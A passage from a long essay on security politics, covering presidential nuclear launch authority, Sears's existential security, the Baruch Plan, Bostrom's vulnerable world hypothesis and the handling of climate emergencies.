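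No freeze followed, but Reagan softened his language and in 1987 signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed, because Gorbachev changed so much else after taking power in 1985.

In both periods, citizens made demands that ordinary institutions could act on. Legislators can vote on a budget or a treaty, and voters can accept or reject a freeze without knowing how a warhead works. Respected experts also contradicted the government in public, which made it harder to dismiss critics as ignorant. The movements changed what governments tested and built, but they did not change the power to launch. Sole authority requires no extra spending or treaty and is not regularly put to a vote, so opponents have to create an occasion to challenge it.

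### The position in 2026

The US president still has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, which the Pentagon reaffirmed in a report to Congress in November 2024. Knight-Boyle cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said they were uncomfortable with this.

Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to order a nuclear strike since at least 2017. The main one, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025, would forbid spending federal money on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* reprints the bill, which defines a first strike as any nuclear attack made before the secretary of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs confirm "that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies.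 Read strictly, this might also prevent a president from launching while enemy missiles were still in the air, so the argument that presidents must be able to act quickly would apply to the bill after all, though clearer wording could fix that.

A bill by Representative Scott Peters would make the secretary of defence certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and lawful. A milder proposal from 2022, which only required notice to Congress, went to two committees the day it was introduced and no further, according to ProPublica's *H.R.8902* (2022). Party loyalty is one obstacle to such bills. Truthout's *Trump Just Inherited Sole Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons on a Whim* reports that when journalists surveyed members of Congress, only one of the five Republicans who replied supported any limit.

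Congress may find it easier to restrict the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear launch decisions than to restrict the president's power to make them. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would not change the president's own power to order a launch.

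New START, the last treaty with binding limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The 2010 treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year and that President Trump ignored the offer because he wanted a new treaty that included China. China refuses to join. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), a State Department official called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate". The practical loss was smaller because inspections had already stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. But treaties also gave the Senate a vote on nuclear policy and the public some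 reliable numbers about the arsenals.

On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Public pressure is also much weaker than it was during the nuclear freeze movement in 1982, although the campaign Back from the Brink supports resolutions in both houses of Congress for eliminating nuclear weapons.

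### What could happen with privately developed technologies

The government owned nuclear weapons from the beginning, which makes them a poor model for a dangerous technology that companies develop.

| | Nuclear weapons | A privately developed technology |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Minutes, if missiles are on their way | Usually months or years during development |
| Physical bottleneck | Plutonium and enriched uranium, which governments control | Perhaps none, or one that companies own |
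| Who holds the secrets | The government | Companies, which may also keep them from the government |
| Who pays | Congress, by annual vote | Investors and customers, with no public vote |
| Evidence available to outsiders | Fallout in air, milk and teeth | Possibly none until something goes wrong |

The first two rows suggest that the strongest excuses for nuclear secrecy and one-person command would not apply. The last three suggest that citizens could start from a worse position than in 1946, because a company can keep a secret or begin a project without a legislature's permission.

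Parts of the American experience could recur. The born-secret rule covers knowledge that private citizens produce, and a legislature could extend it to another field with an ordinary law. The Manhattan Project came with secrecy that outlived the war, though people who call for a similar project for artificial intelligence usually have its money and speed in mind. A few advisers could also settle whether to build something before anyone outside knows the question exists, as happened with the hydrogen bomb. Americans could debate how to use that bomb only after the government had committed itself to building it.

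## Making humanity the thing to be protected

American officials after 1945 defended nuclear secrecy and one-person command as protection for the United States. A nuclear war would also have killed people in countries that had no nuclear weapons and no part in the decision. Some scholars conclude that the problem begins with the choice of referent object, the thing to be protected. They argue that if governments set out to protect humanity instead of the state, the same sense of emergency might lead to disarmament rather than an arms race.

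### Security above the level of the state

Macrosecuritisation is securitisation on a scale above the state. Buzan and Wæver added the idea in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009) because the Copenhagen School had mostly studied the "middle level" of world politics, where states and similar groups treat one another as friends or enemies. Securitisation is easiest at that level because a nation usually has a government to speak for it, an army to act for it and a rival to fear. Humanity has none of these, so anyone speaking for it has to persuade many governments and publics at once, and one great power can defeat the attempt.

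During the Cold War, governments could tie local threats to a larger one. Leaders in Washington and Moscow each described the other side's system as a danger to a whole way of life, so a government facing a provincial rebellion could ask a superpower for weapons by calling the rebels communists or agents of imperialism. Buzan and Wæver call such a linked set of securitisations a constellation. Each superpower regarded a large part of humanity as the threat, so neither was defending humanity as a whole. Warnings about nuclear war are different because the danger extends to people on both sides.

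### Sears's case for existential security

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in 2023, wanted governments to base policy on this larger claim. In his 2020 article on existential security, he argued that human-made dangers to civilisation are a matter of security, because security means protecting something from threats to its survival. Human security is concerned with the safety of individuals and national security with the safety of states, and he found both existing frameworks inadequate. He thought applying national security to a danger everyone shares could make the danger worse.

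An invented example shows how. Suppose that two rival states each face a 1 per cent chance of conquest every year. A state that builds a nuclear arsenal cuts its own chance of conquest to 0.1 per cent, but each arsenal adds a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of a war that destroys civilisation. If both states build one, each faces a yearly danger of about 0.5 per cent, half of what it faced before. A government that counts only its own state's survival will consider the arsenals a success. For humanity, the yearly chance of destruction has risen from zero to 0.4 per cent, and over a century that becomes:

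1 − 0.996^100 ≈ 0.33, or about one in three

The table compares the usual form of national security with the framework that Sears proposed.

| | National security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The state | Humankind |
| Main dangers | Hostile states and armed groups | Human-made threats to civilisation or human survival |
| Main protection | Military force and the balance of power | Mutual restraint and resilience |
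| Who acts | Each government for its own state | Governments and global political institutions |
| Whose future counts | The state's citizens | Present and future generations |

Changing the referent object changes what counts as success. A missile shield that protects one country but leads its rival to build more missiles may improve national security while harming existential security. The audience also grows, because Brazilians and Kenyans have as much at stake in a nuclear war as Americans do. But Sears still relied on states to act, since they have the weapons and would have to give them up.

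### Why great powers put themselves first

Sears examined in his doctoral dissertation why states rarely take extraordinary action for humanity's sake. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a tribute on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the abstract. No world authority can speak or act for humanity, so such action depends on whether the great powers agree. Within each power, people who warn of a danger to humanity compete with people who warn of a danger to the nation. When the second group wins, in Sears's words, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

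He named three conditions that influence which group wins: how stable the distribution of power among states is, how much influence domestic groups have over the people whose support the government needs, and what leaders believe about the threat. A government that expects its rival to overtake it soon, has a powerful arms industry and distrusts the rival's leaders will probably put the nation first.

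The dissertation examined atomic energy in 1942–46, the Biological Weapons Convention in 1968–72 and artificial intelligence since 2014. The convention bans a whole class of weapons, but it did little to constrain the United States or the Soviet Union. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. The convention provided for no inspections, so the Soviet Union was able to expand its programme secretly after signing.

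Part of this explanation is nearly circular. If a macrosecuritisation succeeds only when great powers agree to it, saying that they failed to agree mostly restates the failure. The three conditions are more useful because a historian can look for them before knowing the outcome. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) complain in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that existing research has produced disconnected, improvised explanations and neglected failed cases. They look for an explanation in how people think about time, since calling something an existential threat implies that humanity's time could run out.

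### The Baruch Plan

Governments came closest to treating the atomic bomb as humanity's problem in 1946. The first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in January, set up a commission to propose international control. In March an American committee published the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The committee's consultants, who included Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspection alone would fail, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. They therefore wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if a government seized one, the others would have a clear warning.

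President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. On 14 June Baruch told the commission that the world faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". He said the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share what it knew, but only after a system of control was working. He also went beyond the report by demanding guaranteed punishment for violators and an end to the great powers' veto in such cases.

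Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All states would sign a ban, those with bombs would destroy them within three months, and controls would follow.

| Question | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | Control, then the end of American bombs | A ban and the destruction of bombs, then control |
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority | National governments |
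| Inspection | Broad access from early on | At first very little; later accepted in principle |
| Veto over punishment | None | Kept in the Security Council |

The dispute over inspection was also about secrets. To find uranium, foreign inspectors would have had to travel through the Soviet Union, a closed country, and map its industry, and the maps would have helped American bomber crews choose targets. Without such access, the United States could not have known whether the Soviets were building a bomb. In the autumn, Soviet diplomats said that no veto would apply to the control body's daily work, but they insisted on keeping the veto over punishment.

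Baruch pressed for a vote before several members' terms expired at the end of the year. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and it never took effect.

One explanation for the failure of the Baruch Plan is that no terms would have worked. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and his spies had already supplied a design. Another explanation is that the American terms were to blame. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its work while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified period. Dean Acheson had warned that the demand to give up the veto was pointless, since a state caught building bombs would cause a crisis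 that no voting rule could settle. The United States also tested two atomic bombs at Bikini in July, during the talks, and in August the Atomic Energy Act restricted the sharing of the knowledge Baruch was offering.

Sears's conditions fit both explanations. The American monopoly was sure to be temporary, so each side expected the balance of power to change. Military leaders and many senators resisted giving up the bomb. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work, and the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, says Truman was only half persuaded by international control and Stalin apparently never considered it. The evidence about Stalin makes the first explanation more likely, but it can't rule out the second, because nobody offered Stalin the milder Acheson-Lilienthal terms.

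The 2026 article also explains why the chance did not return. In 1946 people still disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity. By the time most of them recognised the danger, armies, alliances and careers depended on the bomb. Nuclear deterrence may also make major wars less frequent but far worse. Each generation of leaders enjoys most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to its successors, so each has a reason to continue relying on deterrence.

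The question stayed in public view when Baruch appealed to humanity. He spoke in an open session, newspapers printed both sides' proposals, and the Senate would have had to approve a treaty. Three years later, officials treated the hydrogen bomb as a matter of national security, and a few of them decided in secret whether to build it. This contrast supports Sears's argument. But the planned authority would have had no end date, and national legislatures would have lost control of every uranium mine.

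### Hobson and Corry's objections

Hobson and Corry credit Sears with openly stating a theory of security that others in the field had left vague. They doubt that anyone can replace the state with humanity as the thing to be protected and leave the rest of security politics behind.

People differ in how much danger they face and how much they have done to create it, though "humanity" sounds as if it includes everyone equally. In the past, those who spoke for humanity or civilisation excluded people they classed as savages. Hobson and Corry fear that the most powerful states will present their own interests as the interests of the species. Carl Schmitt had similarly written in *The Concept of the Political* that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. The Baruch Plan gives the objection some support. The United States proposed the plan in humanity's name, but the timetable would have made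 it the last country to give up the bomb, and most of the governments that voted for the plan were friendly to it.

Treating distant risks as threats widens the problem from things an inspector can check, such as whether a country has a bomb, to almost any laboratory, school or conversation, since these might one day contribute to a catastrophe.

Hobson and Corry also question Sears's claim that the logic of security stays the same whatever it protects. Wæver based his model on a particular history, in which American officials began around 1940 to speak of national security instead of war and built institutions for a contest between rival states. People trained in those institutions know how to keep secrets, identify enemies and act without permission. If they begin to protect the planet, they may bring these habits with them. Hobson and Corry warn that, in the worst case, making security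 a planetary goal "smuggles in" a global state.

### The best defence of Sears

Sears can reply that he asked for mutual restraint, not a world sovereign. Arms-control treaties limit what governments may do and often require them to publish figures they would prefer to hide. Unequal interests are also a weaker objection to preventing extinction than to most policies made in humanity's name, since extinction would leave no group better off. But they still matter a great deal in deciding who bears the burden of prevention.

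His best argument is that governments already treat nuclear weapons as a security matter, so if scholars refuse to speak of humanity's security, generals will keep speaking of national security. Lewis-Jones adds that failing to think about humanity's survival also defeats the purpose of national security, because no state would survive the collapse of civilisation. Hobson and Corry could accept this and still ask who would enforce the restraint. In a separate paper, Sears defined a great power as a state able to threaten humanity's existence. He counted only China, Russia and the United States, so the states responsible for protecting humanity would be those most able to destroy it.

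Bernstein (2023) responded to Sears's work in the same issue of the journal with *Existential security and the governance challenge*, a paper with a subtitle about confronting the "antinomies of securitisation". Existential security contains at least one antinomy, a conflict between two conclusions that both seem well founded. Leaders may need a sense of emergency before they will give up a powerful weapon, yet the inspections and habits of trust that keep it from returning take decades of routine cooperation. A government that remains in emergency mode is badly suited to that work.

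### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Sears hoped that states could protect humanity by restraining one another, but this restraint would do little about dangers that a few private people could create. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

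In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to explain the danger to other physicists to persuade them to keep quiet, spreading the secret each time. If the government had then closed every physics department, it could not have explained why in public without telling people how to make the bomb. Citizens would have had to obey an extreme law without knowing its purpose, and no legislature could have debated it openly.

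The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, Bostrom supposes, at some point it will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from secretly doing something that nearly everyone opposes.
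- No reliable global body can make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have varied motives. Many act for their own advantage, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is an extreme risk but not necessarily an existential one. He distinguishes four ways it could happen.

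| Bostrom's name | What goes wrong | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Nuclear submarines become easy to find, so neither side can count on retaliating |
| Worse global warming | Millions of people each gain from a slightly harmful act | The climate responds to emissions several times more strongly than it does |
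| Surprising strangelets | A technology carries a hidden risk that careful people miss | A physics experiment accidentally destroys the planet |

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it contains none. The evidence is necessarily thin, because a civilisation that had drawn a black ball would not have survived to record it. The 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, which contaminated the *Lucky Dragon*, shows how experts can err. They expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb produced 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

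He considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing that stops almost every attempt, and effective global governance. He sees limited promise in the first two. He thinks ending all invention would be unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never reach its potential. More targeted measures could give partial protection, such as having a few closely supervised companies make DNA to order instead of letting people buy machines to make it at home.

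### The cost of watching everyone

Bostrom thinks general protection against easy mass destruction would require worldwide surveillance in real time. In some scenarios, it would have to be running before anyone made the dangerous invention. He pictures everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings and pass suspicious ones to officers, who could question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Other software would monitor the officers for abuse. He calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For 8 billion people, that is $1.12 trillion a year.

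The price per person leaves out the people whom the system would wrongly suspect. As an illustration, suppose that 800 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass murder. A monitor detects all 800 and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

7,999,999,200 × 0.001 ≈ 8,000,000

The monitor flags about 8 million innocent people, and only about one flagged person in 10,000 is a plotter. If it makes new errors at this rate every day, an ordinary person has a 31 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

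A human check would help. If the officers also made a mistake about one innocent person in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated to the software's, they would reduce the 8 million to about 8,000. But the mistakes would probably be related, since a chemistry teacher flagged by the software may look suspicious to an officer for the same reason. The workload is less of an obstacle. At ten minutes a case, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could review 8 million cases a day.

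False alarms alone are therefore not a decisive objection to the scheme. If 800 people really could each destroy a city, most of the public might accept the tags, and Bostrom expects that even people very suspicious of surveillance would accept them if nothing else could prevent destruction on that scale. But governments would have to build the system before they knew whether the danger existed. They also could not set an end date, because the next ball drawn from the urn might always be black. A dictator who captured the system could use it to find every opponent, and a permanent world dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

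### Who decides which risks to take?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both study existential risk, think that proposals like this reveal a problem in their own field. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), first circulated in 2021, they argue that researchers pay too little attention to "response risk", the harm that a response to danger may cause. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments had used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the disaster's size and severity. The study does not show that using these provisions caused the additional deaths, because governments may also use more of them when they expect a disaster to go badly.

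They call the habit of answering danger with emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex", and think existential risk is a perfect excuse for it. They also doubt that surveillance would cover the right people, because they think the most likely creators of a catastrophic technology are armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states. These are often the same organisations that would run the surveillance.

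Cremer and Kemp call surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", which makes him sound more committed to it than his conditional argument does. They have better grounds for complaining about how the argument reaches policymakers, since an official could easily remember the proposed remedy and forget that it was conditional. The journal article's summary of policy implications mentions ubiquitous surveillance, and a later popular version told people with influence that fundamental changes to policing or global governance "might be the only way" to stabilise civilisation.

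Cremer and Kemp's deeper objection concerns who defines the risk. Under Bostrom's definition, a peaceful and fair society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, because it never fulfilled its potential. Many people would call that society a success. Cremer and Kemp trace the definition to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs: that people should explore ways of becoming more than human, that the best outcome contains the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now. They doubt that many people share all three. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the belief about total well-being.

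How people define catastrophe affects which policies they favour. Someone who sees technological stagnation as a catastrophe will hesitate to ban dangerous research and may prefer to monitor everyone who could misuse it, while someone who cares mainly about preventing extinction can consider a ban first. Cremer and Kemp point out that states have given up some technologies, including weather modification as a weapon, which the United States used in Vietnam and a 1976 convention prohibited. The precedent is modest, since weather modification was never as useful to armies as nuclear weapons.

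They recommend that researchers study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good, state their moral assumptions, and submit their proposals to citizens' assemblies. They argue that diverse groups judge better than narrow ones, and that voters would reject plans that sacrificed many living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a very good future.

The paper caused an argument before many people had discussed its contents. Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2021 that some colleagues had advised against publishing it and warned that she and Kemp might lose funding, and much of the discussion there was about that charge. Critics also complained that the paper treats a varied field as if everyone in it shared one philosophy. Cremer and Kemp answer that they describe an "ideal type", just as people speak of capitalism although capitalist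 countries differ. The ideal type is a fair description of influential books, but it does not show that a researcher who wants to prevent a pandemic holds any of the three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that people with very different values have reason to prevent extinction.

They are too optimistic about voters. As they mention themselves, elected legislators passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, so democratic approval does not always prevent a Stomp Reflex. Voters can also neglect a danger. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Some regarded it as a worry for the distant future, and others thought they could do nothing about it. A citizens' assembly might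 correct this by giving its members time and evidence, but an assembly in one country would still leave out most of the people its decision could kill.

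## Climate change: alarm without general emergency rule

World leaders already speak about climate change much as Sears wanted them to speak about dangers to humankind. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, calls it a time bomb. In November 2020 John Kerry, Joe Biden's choice as climate envoy, said America would treat it as an "urgent national security threat". The next year the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told the UN Security Council that climate change would send "huddled masses" to other countries' borders. *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!* (McLaren and Corry, 2023) points out that extraordinary cuts in emissions did not follow. Governments have not rationed carbon at home or used cyberattacks to shut down polluting industries abroad.

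Governments have relied on targets, markets and administration to address climate change. The European Union has run a market in emission permits since 2005. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and reports on its progress. In Britain, ministers propose a limit on emissions for each five-year period and Parliament votes on it. Judges have twice ruled that the government's plans for meeting those limits were unlawful.

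Oels (2012) explains that the Copenhagen School warned that securitising climate change could lead governments to force through drastic emissions cuts by undemocratic means, but she found no evidence that this had happened. Moderate warming is almost certain, so only the worst outcomes count as extreme risks, but leaders often invoke those outcomes. Existential language is therefore not enough to take a decision away from legislatures.

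### Corry's distinction between threats and risks

The distinction between threats and risks that Hobson and Corry apply to existential danger helps to explain why climate policy has stayed within ordinary politics. Corry (2012) had already applied it to climate politics in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*. A threat causes harm directly, while a risk is a condition that makes harm possible. For example, a storm surge approaching a city is a threat, while the city's low ground, its weak sea wall and the warming that raises the sea are risks.

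Riskification is Corry's term for treating an issue as a long-term risk to be governed. A speaker argues that certain conditions could lead to serious harm and proposes a programme to change them, and the audience accepts it as a sensible precaution. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, quote Corry's contrast between defending something against a threat and "a plan of action to govern the conditions of possibility for harm".

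| | Securitisation | Riskification |
|---|---|---|
| What officials look for | A direct cause of harm | Conditions that make harm possible |
| What they try to do | Repel or defeat the threat | Change the conditions and make society more resilient |
| Example in climate policy | Forcing another country to close its coal plants | Emission limits, building standards and sea walls |
| How long it lasts | Until the threat has gone | Indefinitely |
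| Main danger | Secrecy, force and hostility between states | Government control over more and more of ordinary life |

In a later article, *The international politics of geoengineering*, Corry (2017) accepts that securitising climate change might give it more urgency. But he thinks it could also turn negotiating partners into enemies and delay an agreement to cut emissions, which needs long cooperation. Risk management can extend to almost any activity that produces carbon. Officials and researchers count the emissions from journeys, meals and buildings, and things people once did without any thought of the state become subject to policy.

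Other writers have argued that "risk" extends securitisation, making exceptional measures permanent and applying them to hypothetical dangers. Corry disagrees and treats risk politics as a distinct activity. His distinction fits most climate policy. A building standard, for example, has no expiry date, but the next parliament can repeal it, and anybody can campaign for its repeal.

The distinction is less reliable when it classifies measures by how officials justify them. Morsut and Engen cite pandemic lockdowns as an example of riskification, because the authorities explained them openly and the public thought them legitimate. Yet lockdowns suspended freedom of movement, and many governments set no end date for their emergency measures, so a measure justified as a precaution can still have exceptional effects on people's rights.

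### Can talk of apocalypse lead to routine management?

The political scientists Chris Methmann and Delf Rothe offered a different explanation in *Politics for the Day after Tomorrow* (2012). They examined international debates about cutting emissions, adapting to warming and the effects of warming on security, and found images of apocalypse alongside piecemeal, technocratic remedies. They thought the images encouraged such remedies, because one overwhelming danger to all of humanity leaves no particular enemy to fight and seems to justify a permanent apparatus for managing it. They compared this with the Christian clergy, whose everyday guidance of believers depended on images of the end of the world.

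Corry treats security and risk as separate, whereas Methmann and Rothe think that the routine management of climate risk depends on the claim that climate change is an existential threat. If they are right, climate administration would lose support once people stopped talking about catastrophe, but on Corry's view it could continue without such talk, as food safety rules do. Nobody has run a test that could decide between the two views.

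The wider research is also divided. In a later book chapter, Oels reports that most studies found that climate security talk had a negligible effect on policy. She contrasts them with several studies, including Methmann and Rothe's, that draw on Michel Foucault's work on how authorities govern through routine practices. These studies do find a change in international climate policy. The two groups disagree partly about whether a new way of planning for disasters counts as an effect.

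The same apocalyptic fear can support either routine management, such as a carbon market, or a global emergency authority. *Apocalyptic thinking in global climate politics*, a summary by the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, describes a later article in which Rothe distinguished three ways of talking about the end of the world. One of them, which he calls eco-catastrophism, calls for planetary emergency management under the United Nations.

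A simpler explanation is that emergency emissions cuts would burden most voters. In 2018 the French government dropped a planned fuel tax rise, an ordinary policy, after weeks of protests by the *gilets jaunes*. McLaren and Corry expect more resistance to strict rationing, because it would limit people's freedom to drive, fly and eat meat, and companies could use investment treaties to claim compensation for lost profits. The benefit would also be hard to see in a country like Britain, which produces only about 1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases.

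It would be difficult for a government to force other countries to cut their emissions, because oil refineries and coal plants are spread across the world and belong to states that can retaliate. McLaren and Corry think attacking these facilities would look disproportionate, and that even trade sanctions would seem hostile.

They add that governments did not treat saving energy as an emergency after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. There was no petrol rationing, several governments cut fuel taxes, and many of the new projects were slow, taking two to three years for gas terminals and ten to fifteen for a nuclear plant. This overstates the case somewhat, because EU governments agreed to cut gas use by 15 per cent, and in December 2022 they used an emergency procedure, which does not require the European Parliament's consent, to speed up permits for wind and solar power for 18 months. Warming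 alone had not led the governments to take these steps, and they were reacting mainly to an energy crisis with an identifiable enemy.

### What climate emergency declarations changed

In December 2016 Darebin, a council in Melbourne, declared a climate emergency. By 2024, according to the Australian campaign group CEDAMIA, more than 2,300 national and local authorities in about 40 countries had done the same. Most of these declarations created no legal powers. Three national votes show how little followed automatically from a declaration.

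| Parliament | Vote | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1 May 2019 | Approved without a division | Parliament adopted a net-zero target eight weeks later by the ordinary procedure |
| Canada, 17 June 2019 | 186 to 63 | The government approved an expanded oil pipeline the next day |
| New Zealand, 2 December 2020 | 76 to 43 | The government promised a carbon-neutral public sector by 2025 |

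In June 2019, after the emergency motion passed, the British Parliament replaced its target of an 80 per cent cut in emissions by 2050 with a target of net zero, meaning that any remaining emissions must be balanced by removals. Work on the new target had begun before the motion. Ministers asked their official climate advisers about it in October 2018, and the advisers published their recommendation the day after the motion passed, so they must have written it before the vote. The protests that led to the motion may have made it easier for politicians to accept the target, but the motion itself supplied neither the legal power nor the money.

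The declaration did more in New Zealand. Jacinda Ardern's government linked it to a NZ$200 million fund, which paid for work such as replacing coal boilers in schools and hospitals. The government could have done this without declaring an emergency, since it needed only a budget. The declaration also did not prevent a later parliament from repealing, in July 2025, a 2018 ban on new offshore oil and gas exploration.

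The three parliaments approved climate emergency declarations that gave their governments no new power, whereas President Trump gained power from a border emergency declaration that Congress rejected. An activist may reasonably call the climate declarations empty, but because they grant no new power, a climate emergency can last for years without suspending anybody's rights.

### Emergency measures to protect a way of life

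McLaren and Corry argue that scholars have been looking for exceptional measures in the wrong place. They use "societal security" for cases where the thing to be protected is a dominant group's identity or way of life. If that way of life depends on cheap fossil fuels, people can present climate protesters, migrants and even rapid cuts in emissions as threats to it. President George H. W. Bush made an early version of this argument before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, when he said that the American way of life was not up for negotiation.

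Their strongest evidence concerns protest. In 2021 Priti Patel, the British home secretary, accused environmental protesters of "undermining our way of life". The Public Order Act 2023 then made it a crime to attach oneself to an object or dig a tunnel in ways that cause serious disruption. It also created an offence of interfering with key infrastructure, which includes roads, airports, oil and gas facilities and newspaper printing works. In New South Wales a court jailed an activist in 2022 for blocking traffic, and the state premier said that people who put "our way of life at risk" should be punished severely. An appeal judge quashed the sentence three months later.

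In the United States, state legislators proposed more than 30 bills to restrict protest in the first three months of 2021, many with direct support from the oil and gas industry. Some bills would have protected drivers who negligently killed protesters on a road.

*Criminalisation and Repression of Climate and Environmental Protests* (2024), by University of Bristol researchers led by Oscar Berglund, compared arrest rates across countries. Police made arrests at about 17 per cent of climate and environmental protests in Britain and 20 per cent in Australia, against an international average of under 7 per cent. Part of the gap may reflect more frequent road blockades by British and Australian activists rather than repression.

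British courts have since both upheld and limited these measures. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam of Just Stop Oil to five years in prison, and four others to four years each, for planning to block London's orbital motorway. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal reduced Hallam's sentence to four years and cut five of the other fifteen sentences it reviewed. In May 2025 it ruled against a regulation that had let the police restrict protests causing "more than minor" disruption. The judges held that disruption was not "serious" merely because it was more than minor. The House of Lords had rejected this threshold in early 2023, but ministers then reintroduced it in a form that Parliament could approve or reject but not amend.

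Protest law continued to tighten, though climate change was no longer the main reason. The Crime and Policing Bill, which Parliament was still debating in early 2026, would ban face coverings at protests in areas the police choose. In October 2025, chiefly in response to demonstrations about Gaza, ministers said they would also require the police to consider the cumulative disruption of repeated protests. In the United States, a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace in March 2025 to pay a pipeline company more than $660 million over protests in 2016 and 2017. A judge later cut the sum to about $345 million.

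It is doubtful whether all this counts as securitisation under the 1998 definition. Legislatures passed most of the laws, the public could read them, and judges struck down some measures. But the laws weaken dissent, and most have no end date. McLaren and Corry also report that British judges jailed several defendants for contempt because they mentioned climate change to a jury against orders. Courts have reasons to keep political speeches out of trials, but such orders prevent defendants from explaining to the jury why they acted.

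The evidence on migration is weaker. McLaren and Corry show that officials and far-right parties cite future climate migrants when they defend tighter borders, and that the largest emitters spend on average 2.3 times as much on border security as on climate finance. But governments were fortifying borders long before they mentioned the climate. The budget comparison shows these governments' priorities, but it does not show that fear of climate migration caused the spending.

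The clearest use of emergency powers in climate politics was to promote fossil fuels. On 20 January 2025 President Trump declared a national energy emergency and called for more oil, gas and coal, leaving wind and solar out of his definition of energy. The Interior Department then limited some environmental reviews, which could previously take years, to 28 days. Just before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Energy Department used a separate emergency power to order it to stay open, then renewed the order every 90 days. In February 2025 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against ending the national energy emergency.

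### The emergency case for solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The most discussed method is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had this effect, cooling the planet by about half a degree for a year or so.

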